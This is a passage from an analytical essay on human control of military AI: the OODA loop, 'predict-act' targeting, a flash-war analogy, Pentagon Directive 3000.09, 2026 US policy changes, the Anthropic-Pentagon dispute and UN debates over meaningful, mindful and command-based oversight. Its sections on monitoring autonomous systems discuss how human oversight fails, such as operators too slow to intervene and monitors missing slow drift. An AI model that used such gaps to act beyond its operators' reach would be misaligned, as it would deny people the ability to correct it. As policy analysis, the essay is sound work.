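An enemy can make this worse by feeding the first program false data. Raska also quotes an unnamed defence expert who says that armed forces point their sensors according to what they have already analysed, and analyse what they already think they need to know. With faster software, they would then confirm a wrong idea sooner. Raska offers no measurements of these effects, and says that a loop run entirely by AI is still largely theoretical.

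### From a loop to a straight line

Sam White, deputy director of the Center for Strategic Leadership at the US Army War College, thinks part of this future is already here. In *Untying the OODA Loop*, White (2026) argues that armed forces are turning the loop into a straight line from prediction to action, in three stages.

In the first stage, observing and orienting merge into "recognition", and a person then decides and acts. The F-35 fighter's software combines data from radar, cameras and other forces into one picture on the pilot's visor. An Army system called Soldier Borne Mission Command puts maps, drone video and markers for warm targets into a soldier's field of view. Maven turns sensor data into targets for a headquarters.

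In the second stage, the machine moves from recognition to "anticipation" and works out what the enemy might do next, but people still make the decision. In tests by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, an AI flew a modified F-16 called the X-62A against human pilots and moved into position before they made their manoeuvres. Ukrainian drone swarms reassign roles among themselves in anticipation of jamming. Other software analyses terrain, supply routes and past movements to forecast, days ahead, where an enemy will set up defensive positions.

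In the third stage, "predict-act", the machine selects one prediction, gives it a confidence score and acts without waiting for a human decision if the score passes a threshold that somebody set earlier. White's examples are the air defence systems Aegis, Phalanx and Iron Dome, and Ukrainian attack drones that steer themselves through the last part of their flight when the enemy jams the signal.

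These examples support less than White claims. Aegis and Iron Dome do not always fire by themselves. Captain Rogers had to turn a key on the Vincennes, and an operator can make the launch decision for Iron Dome. "Predict" also has two meanings here. The Phalanx uses physics to predict where a missile already in flight will be in a second or two. White warns about machines that predict an attack before anyone launches it, which none of the listed weapons does. The Phalanx is also not a straight line in an engineer's sense, because it tracks its own bullets and corrects its aim in a control loop that has no person in it.

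### Choosing a number in advance

Suppose a ship's computer estimates how likely each approaching object is to be a missile, and fires at any object it rates at 95 per cent or more. A person chose that threshold, perhaps months earlier, but nobody decides whether to fire at a particular object. The Pentagon's 2022 summary calls for similar "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven" authorities, though it does not say that machines would use them.

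White advises commanders to demand near-certainty in an ambiguous crisis and to accept less certainty when defending against a fast attack. Arithmetic supports this. Let *p* be the chance that the prediction is right, *F* the harm of acting when it is wrong, and *M* the harm of not acting when it is right. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*F* from acting and *pM* from waiting, so acting is better when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a mistaken shot wastes one interceptor and a missed missile does 99 times as much harm, the ship should fire whenever *p* is above 1 per cent. If a mistaken strike could start a war 99 times as bad as the attack it was meant to prevent, the threshold should be 99 per cent.

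This works only if a score of 95 per cent means a 95 per cent chance that the object is a missile. Suppose engineers tuned the program on a test range where half the objects were missiles. On that range, a score of 95 per cent means that the radar readings are 19 times as likely to come from a missile as from something harmless. Near a busy airport, where perhaps one object in 1,000 is a missile, the same readings mean only about a 2 per cent chance of a missile. If the program still showed 95 per cent and fired, it would nearly always be firing at something harmless. A commander who sets the threshold therefore needs to know the conditions under which the program was tuned and whether they have changed.

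### What recognition involves

Readers commented beneath White's article that it starts from the simplified loop, and one asked what the extra arrows in Boyd's diagram were for. The arrow from orientation to action covers what people do without stopping to decide, so Boyd had already allowed for a path like White's, at least for people. But a pilot who acts from habit may notice that the habit is failing, while a threshold of 95 per cent stays the same until somebody changes it.

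Another reader argued that White is wrong to treat the picture on the F-35 pilot's visor as orientation, because it is a better form of observation. Orientation determines which predictions seem plausible and which oddities a staff takes seriously. A machine that goes straight from data to "recognition" may skip this work rather than speed it up. The reader seems right about Boyd. White considers it academic whether predict-act is a new version of the loop or a replacement for it, because the risks are the same, but the answer affects the remedy. The article's safeguards mostly check the machine's output, and the reader also wants pauses in which people ask what evidence would change their minds.

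Much of the dispute is about the psychologist Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model. White summarises it as the finding that experienced leaders, rather than comparing lists of options, recognise a pattern and respond to it. White says the new systems have in effect automated that step. According to the reader, recognition is only one part of Klein's model. The expert also notices when something expected is missing, imagines a course of action far enough ahead to see where it might fail, and builds a story about what is causing the events.

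In one of Klein's best-known cases, a fire lieutenant led a crew into a house to put out what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. Water had little effect, and the living room was hotter and quieter than it should have been. He did not know why, but he ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement. The lieutenant saved his crew because he noticed that the fire did not fit the usual pattern, whereas a program that only matched patterns might have labelled it a kitchen fire with high confidence.

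Comparing events with expectations is the part of Klein's model that matters most when an enemy is trying to deceive, and White's summary therefore leaves out something important. But people do not always make this comparison. The crew of the Vincennes mistook an aircraft for an attacking fighter, and most of them missed the evidence that it was climbing. A machine could also compare events with predictions and raise an alarm when they differ. An army can test in exercises whether people or machines do this better in a particular task.

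### The flash crash

White fears that two nuclear powers with predict-act systems could slide into an "algorithmic flash war". In this scenario, a faulty sensor makes one side's machine act, the other side's machine responds, and they keep responding to each other before any leader knows there is a crisis. White compares this to 6 May 2010, when American shares collapsed within minutes and lost, by White's estimate, roughly a trillion dollars in value.

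White blames high-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell in fractions of a second. American market regulators gave a more complicated account that September. An investment company had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts at 9 per cent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised trading volume, so the company's program sold faster. The programs formed a feedback loop that nobody had designed, though each followed its rule and none had to make a wrong prediction.

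Two automated armies could form such a loop too, because each side's action becomes the other side's input, even though each system may look like a straight line from prediction to action. If every response is 20 per cent stronger than the one before, the tenth is about six times as strong as the original mistake. If every response is 20 per cent weaker, the tenth is about a tenth as strong. The speed of the machines affects how long people have to step in, which could be ten days or ten seconds, but not whether the responses grow or shrink.

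Johnson raises a similar worry, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in systems that are both complex, so their parts interact in unforeseen ways, and tightly coupled, so one failure sets off the next before anyone can react. Daniels cites a 2020 wargame by the research organisation RAND in which machine speed led to quicker escalation, and machines responded less well than people might to signals that the other side wanted to de-escalate. This supports the same worry, though one wargame is modest evidence.

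The comparison fits cyberattacks best, because they can happen as fast as trades. It fits missiles and ships less well, because they take minutes or days to arrive. It hardly fits purely defensive weapons, because two ships that each have a Phalanx will not start a battle if each gun fires only at incoming missiles. A flash war requires machines that are allowed to strike first, or to strike back at something other than the incoming weapon.

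Circuit-breakers would also work less well in war than in markets. In 2010 an automatic rule stopped trading in the futures contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover. White wants similar circuit-breakers for military networks, with restraint as the automatic response to uncertainty. But the futures exchange could stop everyone trading those contracts at once. No one can pause both sides of a war, so a government that pauses alone has to trust that its forces can survive the wait. The stock exchanges also cancelled some of the worst share trades later, which is impossible with a military strike.

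### Grayson's faster loop

Timothy Grayson proposes a way to gain speed while people still make the decisions. In "Breaking the OODA Loop", his chapter in Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie's *Human, Machine, War* (2025), he uses "breaking" to mean dividing the loop into parts so that it runs faster. Grayson advised the secretary of the Air Force before joining Leidos, a defence contractor with an interest in selling such systems.

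Grayson gives each step to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. In air combat, the machine observes and acts, and is slightly better at orienting. The person decides, with suggestions from an AI assistant. Grayson's view of orienting seems to contradict Johnson's because they use the word differently. Grayson mostly means calculating positions, speeds and fuel, which computers do well, while Johnson means understanding what the situation is about.

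Grayson also wants to change how much each person controls. A senior commander usually directs many units in little detail, and an air battle manager directs a few fighters in great detail. Nobody can direct everything in detail, even with AI, so Grayson would let people briefly widen or deepen their control when they need to. Suppose one battle manager's fighters face too many enemy aircraft. The machine finds a destroyer and another group of fighters nearby that could help, checks whether they are in range, and marks each option green, yellow or red. The people agree who will take which targets, and the machine passes on the tracks and keeps the aircraft out of one another's way.

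Grayson's evidence is a 2019 wargame that a Washington think tank ran for DARPA. One force was conventional, and the other spread about the same firepower over a greater variety of cheaper equipment. The second force's commanders had simple software to help them manage it. They made more decisions and achieved objectives that the conventional force could not. They lost more equipment, but less of the valuable kind. He thinks they decided faster partly because each decision put less at risk.

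The game changed the equipment and the software together, so it cannot show how much the software contributed. DARPA was also testing an idea it was developing itself. Still, the game suggests an answer to The Cipher Brief, which is that commanders may be able to save time by making smaller decisions as well as by giving decisions up. This works only if the decisions are small for everyone they affect. A commander who risks only a cheap drone has little reason to hesitate, but the people in the building it is about to hit are in as much danger as they would be from an expensive one.

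## Rules and proposals that replace or keep the phrase

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 is the main rule on how many decisions an American commander may hand to a weapon. It requires weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. In June 2026 Donald Trump ordered another update.

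### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose targets and attack them by itself after somebody has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive permits both. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, points out in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the directive does not require a human in the loop for every use of force and leaves open where and how people should exercise judgment.

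Annett and Giordano write that the directive requires human involvement in all engagements by AI-based systems. This is true only if "involvement" includes designing the weapon or switching it on, because the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no human action once it is switched on.

Most of the directive's safeguards apply before anyone uses the weapon. Under the 2023 text, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Engineers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions. A member of Congress quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the procedures also keep such weapons within a limited area and allow for termination.

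The directive is more specific about the interface than most promises of a human in the loop. DiNapoli quotes its requirements that controls and displays be "readily understandable" to trained operators and that training help them understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy. But the directive sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how long an operator can watch a screen.

Some weapons can skip the senior review, including supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other objects. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify, although Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The Pentagon can also waive the review when it urgently needs a weapon. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, so outsiders can hardly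 tell what level of judgment it has found "appropriate". A measure summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks AI policy, would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, including the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its duration.

### Software that is not a weapon

The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover most decision-support software. DiNapoli gives an example from an Army demonstration in 2020. A ground station called TITAN combined data from many sources, a program called Prometheus recognised threats in the data and produced coordinates, and a third system, FIRESTORM, matched the targets with weapons. Michael Meier, an Army adviser on the law of war, pointed out that none of the three is a weapon system. They could also go without the legal review the Pentagon gives to new weapons.

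If an officer then fires an ordinary guided missile at the coordinates, the missile counts as semi-autonomous under the directive because an operator has "selected" the target. So the rules apply to the last step, after software has found the target and suggested how to attack it.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by extending the definition of a weapon system to include software that combines sensor data and selects targets. That would bring a system like Maven under the directive's testing rules. But the definition would need a limit, because a digital map also helps an officer choose targets. A rule could cover only software that nominates or ranks particular people or places for attack, which would include Lavender and Maven but exclude the map.

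NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific ways of testing it. This claim is too broad, because the directive's 2023 text applies the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI to autonomous weapons and requires their software to be tested.

### The changes of 2026

Trump signed the order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the directive every year. *Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article published as the deadline arrived in early September, urged the Pentagon to build human control into the weapons instead of concentrating on definitions. An update may have changed the requirements quoted above, which come from the 2023 text.

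The memorandum does not use the word "loop", but it describes the role of a person on the loop. It calls for AI that is "controllable", which it defines as being able to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action.

The Pentagon had already moved in this direction in its targeting doctrine. Officials approved a revision in April without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revised doctrine describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions, and predicts future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide any.

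When Bloomberg asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This does not contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine describes a possible future. But the official did not specify in the reply which decisions are critical.

### The nuclear promise

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy, committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The White House's 2024 framework on AI forbade agencies to use AI to remove that human.

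The 2024 ban has probably lapsed. It was in the framework that accompanied National Security Memorandum 25, and Trump's new memorandum rescinds that memorandum along with its "associated guidance". DiNapoli still quotes the ban as current policy. The new memorandum never mentions nuclear weapons, so Trump may not have intended to drop the ban, and a classified annex could contain something similar. The new memorandum does not name the 2022 review, which is a separate document, but the review states an earlier administration's policy, and a later president can replace it.

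The American nuclear wording is clearer than most uses of the phrase because it identifies the decision and includes the steps that inform it. In September 1983 Soviet satellites wrongly reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. Petrov was not deciding whether to launch anything, so a rule that applied only to the launch could have let a machine send the warning straight to the Soviet leadership. Even the American wording, though, does not require the background knowledge that helped Petrov, who expected a real attack to involve many more missiles and knew that the warning system was new.

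### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Early in 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, whose model Claude is part of Maven, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as unprecedented coercion of a prominent American technology company. An appeals court has since upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to a headline listed beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

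Much of the dispute is about who sets the limits. No American law bans fully autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite or waive, so "any lawful use" leaves the Pentagon free to change the limits, while a clause in a contract would not. But a supplier that can restrict its software during a war would have power over military operations that voters did not give it. The White House memorandum therefore requires contracts or other arrangements that prevent companies from disabling AI the armed forces depend on.

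*National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, interprets the memorandum as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit government use. The memorandum's text is a little narrower, since it refers to companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy and allows exceptions of up to a year.

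Anthropic's safeguard on weapons reportedly covered fully autonomous ones. On its face, it would not stop an officer from approving a target that Claude had ranked, however briefly the officer looked at it. The safeguard may also be hard to apply. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### The wording in Geneva

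Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, the treaty's members agreed that a group of government experts should spend two years developing an international instrument. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted countries to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that the group had no mandate to negotiate one, which 163 states had called for in a General Assembly committee the month before.

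The experts already have a text to work from. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) says the experts' final report to the conference set out "elements for an instrument". By 2025 the group had moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026). The new wording looks like a compromise. "Appropriate" and "judgement" resemble the language of the Pentagon's directive, while "control" is the word campaigners wanted and the United States had resisted.

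| Text | Wording | Could a weapon fire with nobody approving the shot? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Yes |
| Nuclear framework (2024, probably lapsed) | A human "in the loop" for critical actions | No, for nuclear weapons |
| Pentagon targeting doctrine (2026), on future systems | "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" | Yes |
| Pentagon statement (2026) | "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" | Not if the shot counts as critical |
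| UN expert group (2025) | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Depends on the context |

The main proposals for a treaty would not require a human to approve every shot either. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Both proposals could allow a ship's gun that shoots down missiles by itself, if its effects are predictable enough.

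### What makes control meaningful?

"Meaningful human control" entered the UN talks in 2014 through a paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons. The paper argued that a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information, does not have meaningful control. Governments have never agreed on a definition of the phrase. DiNapoli collects four definitions and adds a fifth.

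| Definition | What the person does | Attention and time | Information and interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Committee for Robot Arms Control, 2014 | Judges whether the attack is necessary and appropriate | Takes an active part, with enough time to deliberate | Full awareness of the target area and a quick way to stop |
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS), 2015 | Makes informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon | Conscious decisions, but no set time | Enough information to ensure the action is lawful |
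| Article 36, 2016 | Judges, acts and can intervene | In good time | Accurate information about the technology and its context |
| ICRC, 2017 | Supervises and can intervene | Limits on how long the weapon operates | Enough understanding of the weapon and its surroundings |
| DiNapoli, 2026 | Can "understand and shape" the system's outcomes | Not specified | Not specified |

The first definition would clearly exclude the officer who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names. DiNapoli's could also exclude him, though less directly, because the officer did not understand how the names had got onto the list. DiNapoli criticises the loop for having no minimum standard, yet proposes a definition with fewer requirements than the older ones.

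He does this deliberately, because he thinks a detailed standard would be less useful. All the older definitions except CNAS's require somebody to be able to intervene. DiNapoli says this requirement conflicts with what armed forces already do, since at least 30 countries use autonomous or semi-autonomous defensive weapons. The conflict may be smaller than he suggests, because operators may be too slow to prevent the first mistaken shot but can still switch the weapon off before the next one.

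In DiNapoli's account, people can control a system when they design and test it, when they operate it, and when they supervise it. Less involvement at one stage requires more at another. He compares this to a father walking through a park with his own child and a neighbour's. Years of teaching let him trust his own child to stop at the road, but he may need to grab the hand of the neighbour's child. DiNapoli thinks C-RAM can be under meaningful human control even when it fires without an operator's approval, because engineers have decided in advance what counts as an incoming round.

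This seems right for C-RAM, whose targets follow paths that engineers can describe well. But the trade between stages can fail, as it did with Patriot. The Army relied on crews to compensate for errors that tests had already revealed, and they couldn't do that in about a minute, however involved they were. Patriot also exposes a gap in the test, which requires only that "a human" be able to understand and shape the outcome. Patriot's testers understood the problem, but the the people who could stop the launch were its crews. The person who can stop a weapon needs to know what mistakes it tends to make, even if, as DiNapoli says, an operator does not need to understand everything, just as a soldier can fire a mortar without knowing Newton's physics.

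Others object that no human standard can work because AI handles more data than a person could check. DiNapoli answers that a conductor does not have to play every instrument. This is a good reply to the idea that control means repeating the machine's work. But a conductor hears a wrong note at once, and targeting officers often lack that feedback and may never find out that they approved the wrong house as a target.

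DiNapoli considers the vagueness of "meaningful" a strength, like that of the "reasonable person" standard courts use to judge negligence. Courts have clarified that standard by deciding many cases in public. The Pentagon's reviews of autonomous weapons are mostly secret, so a vague standard there could stay vague for decades.

### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues think "control" is the wrong word for machines that act largely by themselves. They argue that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. Their criticism applies to the 2014 definition in the table, which requires a commander to notice and react to any change in the target area, but not to DiNapoli's, which allows people to exercise control through design and supervision.

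Their alternative, "meaningful human command", builds on mission command, which has the same Prussian roots as the German practice that Boyd admired. The commander sets the aim and lets subordinates choose how to achieve it, but also decides how much risk is acceptable, assigns roles, sets constraints and monitors progress. For example, a commander might tell a group of armed drones to keep a road open until dusk, attack only armoured vehicles and stay out of a certain village.

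This gives the commander clear tasks, but mission command also depends on trust and shared understanding. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that several of its principles apply to machines only in some contexts. In the practice Boyd described, a subordinate could object that an aim was unrealistic. Engineers could build something similar into the drones, so that they report when they cannot keep the road open without entering the village. Monitoring is harder, because even a commander who has given excellent orders will be poor at noticing when one of 40 drones goes wrong, unless the display helps or somebody else shares the work.

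### Mindful control

In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* (2026), Arthur Holland Michel wants to replace "meaningful" control with "mindful" control. He objects that an army can have all the equipment for meaningful control, including a switch to stop the weapon, without anyone being obliged to use it. Under mindful control, the user must be present, conscious and undistracted, and must reach a deliberate judgment. The user should also notice their own tiredness, stress and bias, an ability psychologists call metacognition.

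This is the only one of the 2026 proposals that centres on attention. Under it, the interface could require the user to check other sources to confirm that no civilians are near a target before approving an attack. Investigators could apply the same standard after an accident by asking whether the user was attentive or trusted the AI uncritically.

Holland Michel calls the standard measurable but does not explain how to measure it. Telling people to be mindful probably won't be enough. In Mackworth's experiments, urging people to be attentive did not stop them from missing more signals over time, while breaks did. An army that took the standard seriously would have to change its shifts, staffing and targets per officer. The standard could also mislead accident inquiries. The petty officer on the Vincennes who kept calling out updates on the airliner was paying close attention, but he still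 wrongly reported that it was descending. An inquiry that looked only at the user's state of mind might miss the display that made the error easy.

Holland Michel also writes that "it is impossible to rush a mindful act". If so, no one could mindfully approve each shot from a C-RAM, which leaves only a few seconds to decide. An army would have to give up the weapon or apply the standard of mindfulness to the earlier decision to switch it on.

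### Watching the system instead of each shot

Santoro would no longer use human approval of individual shots as the main safeguard. In his example, soldiers have a report linking a white van to a threat, but any particular white van may be harmless. They look at how it moves, when it appears and how close it is to known dangers. Santoro argues that if these clues are regular enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle put them into a model, which will apply them without fear or fatigue. If the situation is too unusual for the model, he sees no reason to expect a frightened soldier to do better.

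An army also has to choose how many real threats it is willing to miss to spare harmless vans. Santoro thinks it should make this choice beforehand, through its doctrine and rules, and build it into the system. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as attacks drifting from the pattern its designers expected. Responsibility for errors would extend to the people who designed, bought and deployed the system, and would depend on whether they had made an honest mistake, been negligent or done wrong on purpose.

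On this argument, a weapon with no human in the loop can be permissible, and even preferable, if its designers have made the right choices. Santoro's case is strongest where the operator has "no more information than the system itself". The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was almost in that position, but the solution there could be to give the operator more information. Similarly, a reviewer at Minab with a recent photograph could have stopped the strike without being smarter than the software.

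The new monitoring job also has a statistical problem. Suppose a system normally attacks the wrong target 5 per cent of the time, and a change in the enemy's behaviour raises this to 10 per cent. A monitor who wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, needs the results of roughly 150 attacks. By then the system will have hit about 15 wrong targets. Detection will take longer if nobody investigates who died. A sudden breakdown is much easier to notice, so this monitoring would work better against a jammed sensor than against a slow drift.

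Monitors also have to know what to do when they find a problem. Putting the Patriot launchers on standby after the Tornado shootdown did not deal with the false tracks that led to the loss of the F/A-18.

### Building the commander's intent in first

Annett and Giordano (2026) also think the final approval comes too late. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, first published by Breaking Defense, they call the usual promise of human approval "as obvious as it is wrong". They propose to build the commander's intent and the limits on an operation into the AI system, so that these shape its behaviour continuously. They also say doctrine should define the extent and type of human involvement, which is close to what critics of the loop have been asking for.

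For example, a commander may want to stop trucks from supplying an enemy position. If the limits apply only at the final review, the software may propose 20 attacks on trucks in a market town, which an officer must reject one by one. If the commander has already told the system to avoid inhabited places, it can look for trucks on open roads instead, which gives the officer better options.

The weakness is that early instructions can be bad. According to +972, Lavender's threshold and the fixed limits on civilian deaths were human preferences built into the process. Patriot's broad criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too. In both cases, these early choices caused much of the harm, and the people at the end of the process had little chance to correct them.

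Annett and Giordano still keep late checks, since their longer account of the model includes a mandatory check with a human in the loop. This is sensible, because a commander who writes the limits on Monday cannot foresee a funeral on the road on Thursday. But the proposal therefore adds to human approval instead of replacing it, and somebody must still decide how long the check takes and what the officer sees.

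### The case for keeping the phrase

DiNapoli grants that the loop metaphor has "undoubted" appeal, in effect because it briefly describes how people relate to an automated process and reassures them that somebody will be accountable. A legislator or a voter can understand "nothing fires until a person says so" without reading a directive. None of the substitutes is as easy to explain, and people can disagree about whether a particular arrangement is "meaningful", "mindful" or "appropriate".

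The phrase can also make a policy change visible. The Pentagon's new targeting doctrine distinguishes systems with a "human in the loop" from ones in which AI initiates actions. Bloomberg could report a clear shift because the old term had a fairly definite meaning. If the earlier doctrine had required only appropriate judgment, the Pentagon could have made the same change without altering the wording.

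INSS's *Decision Based Artificial Intelligence* keeps the term for one of three arrangements. It proposes a human in the loop for decisions that commit a country to a course of action, because this gives "legal clarity and escalation control". It proposes a human on the loop where a force needs a machine's speed. In the third arrangement, a human "near" the loop influences how the machine frames problems and what thresholds it uses. "Near" will probably confuse people as much as the older labels, but choosing an arrangement to suit the decision is a sound idea.

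Requiring a human in the loop for every weapon would be too strict, since it would forbid a ship's gun from firing automatically at a missile seconds away. The requirement makes much more sense for nuclear weapons, because a government would face the decision very rarely, a mistaken launch could kill millions of people, and nobody could call it back. Rival governments can also state the rule in one sentence, as Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did in November 2024 when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The rule would not ensure that a president had good information or enough time, but it would rule out a machine that launches by itself, which a standard of "appropriate" judgment might allow.
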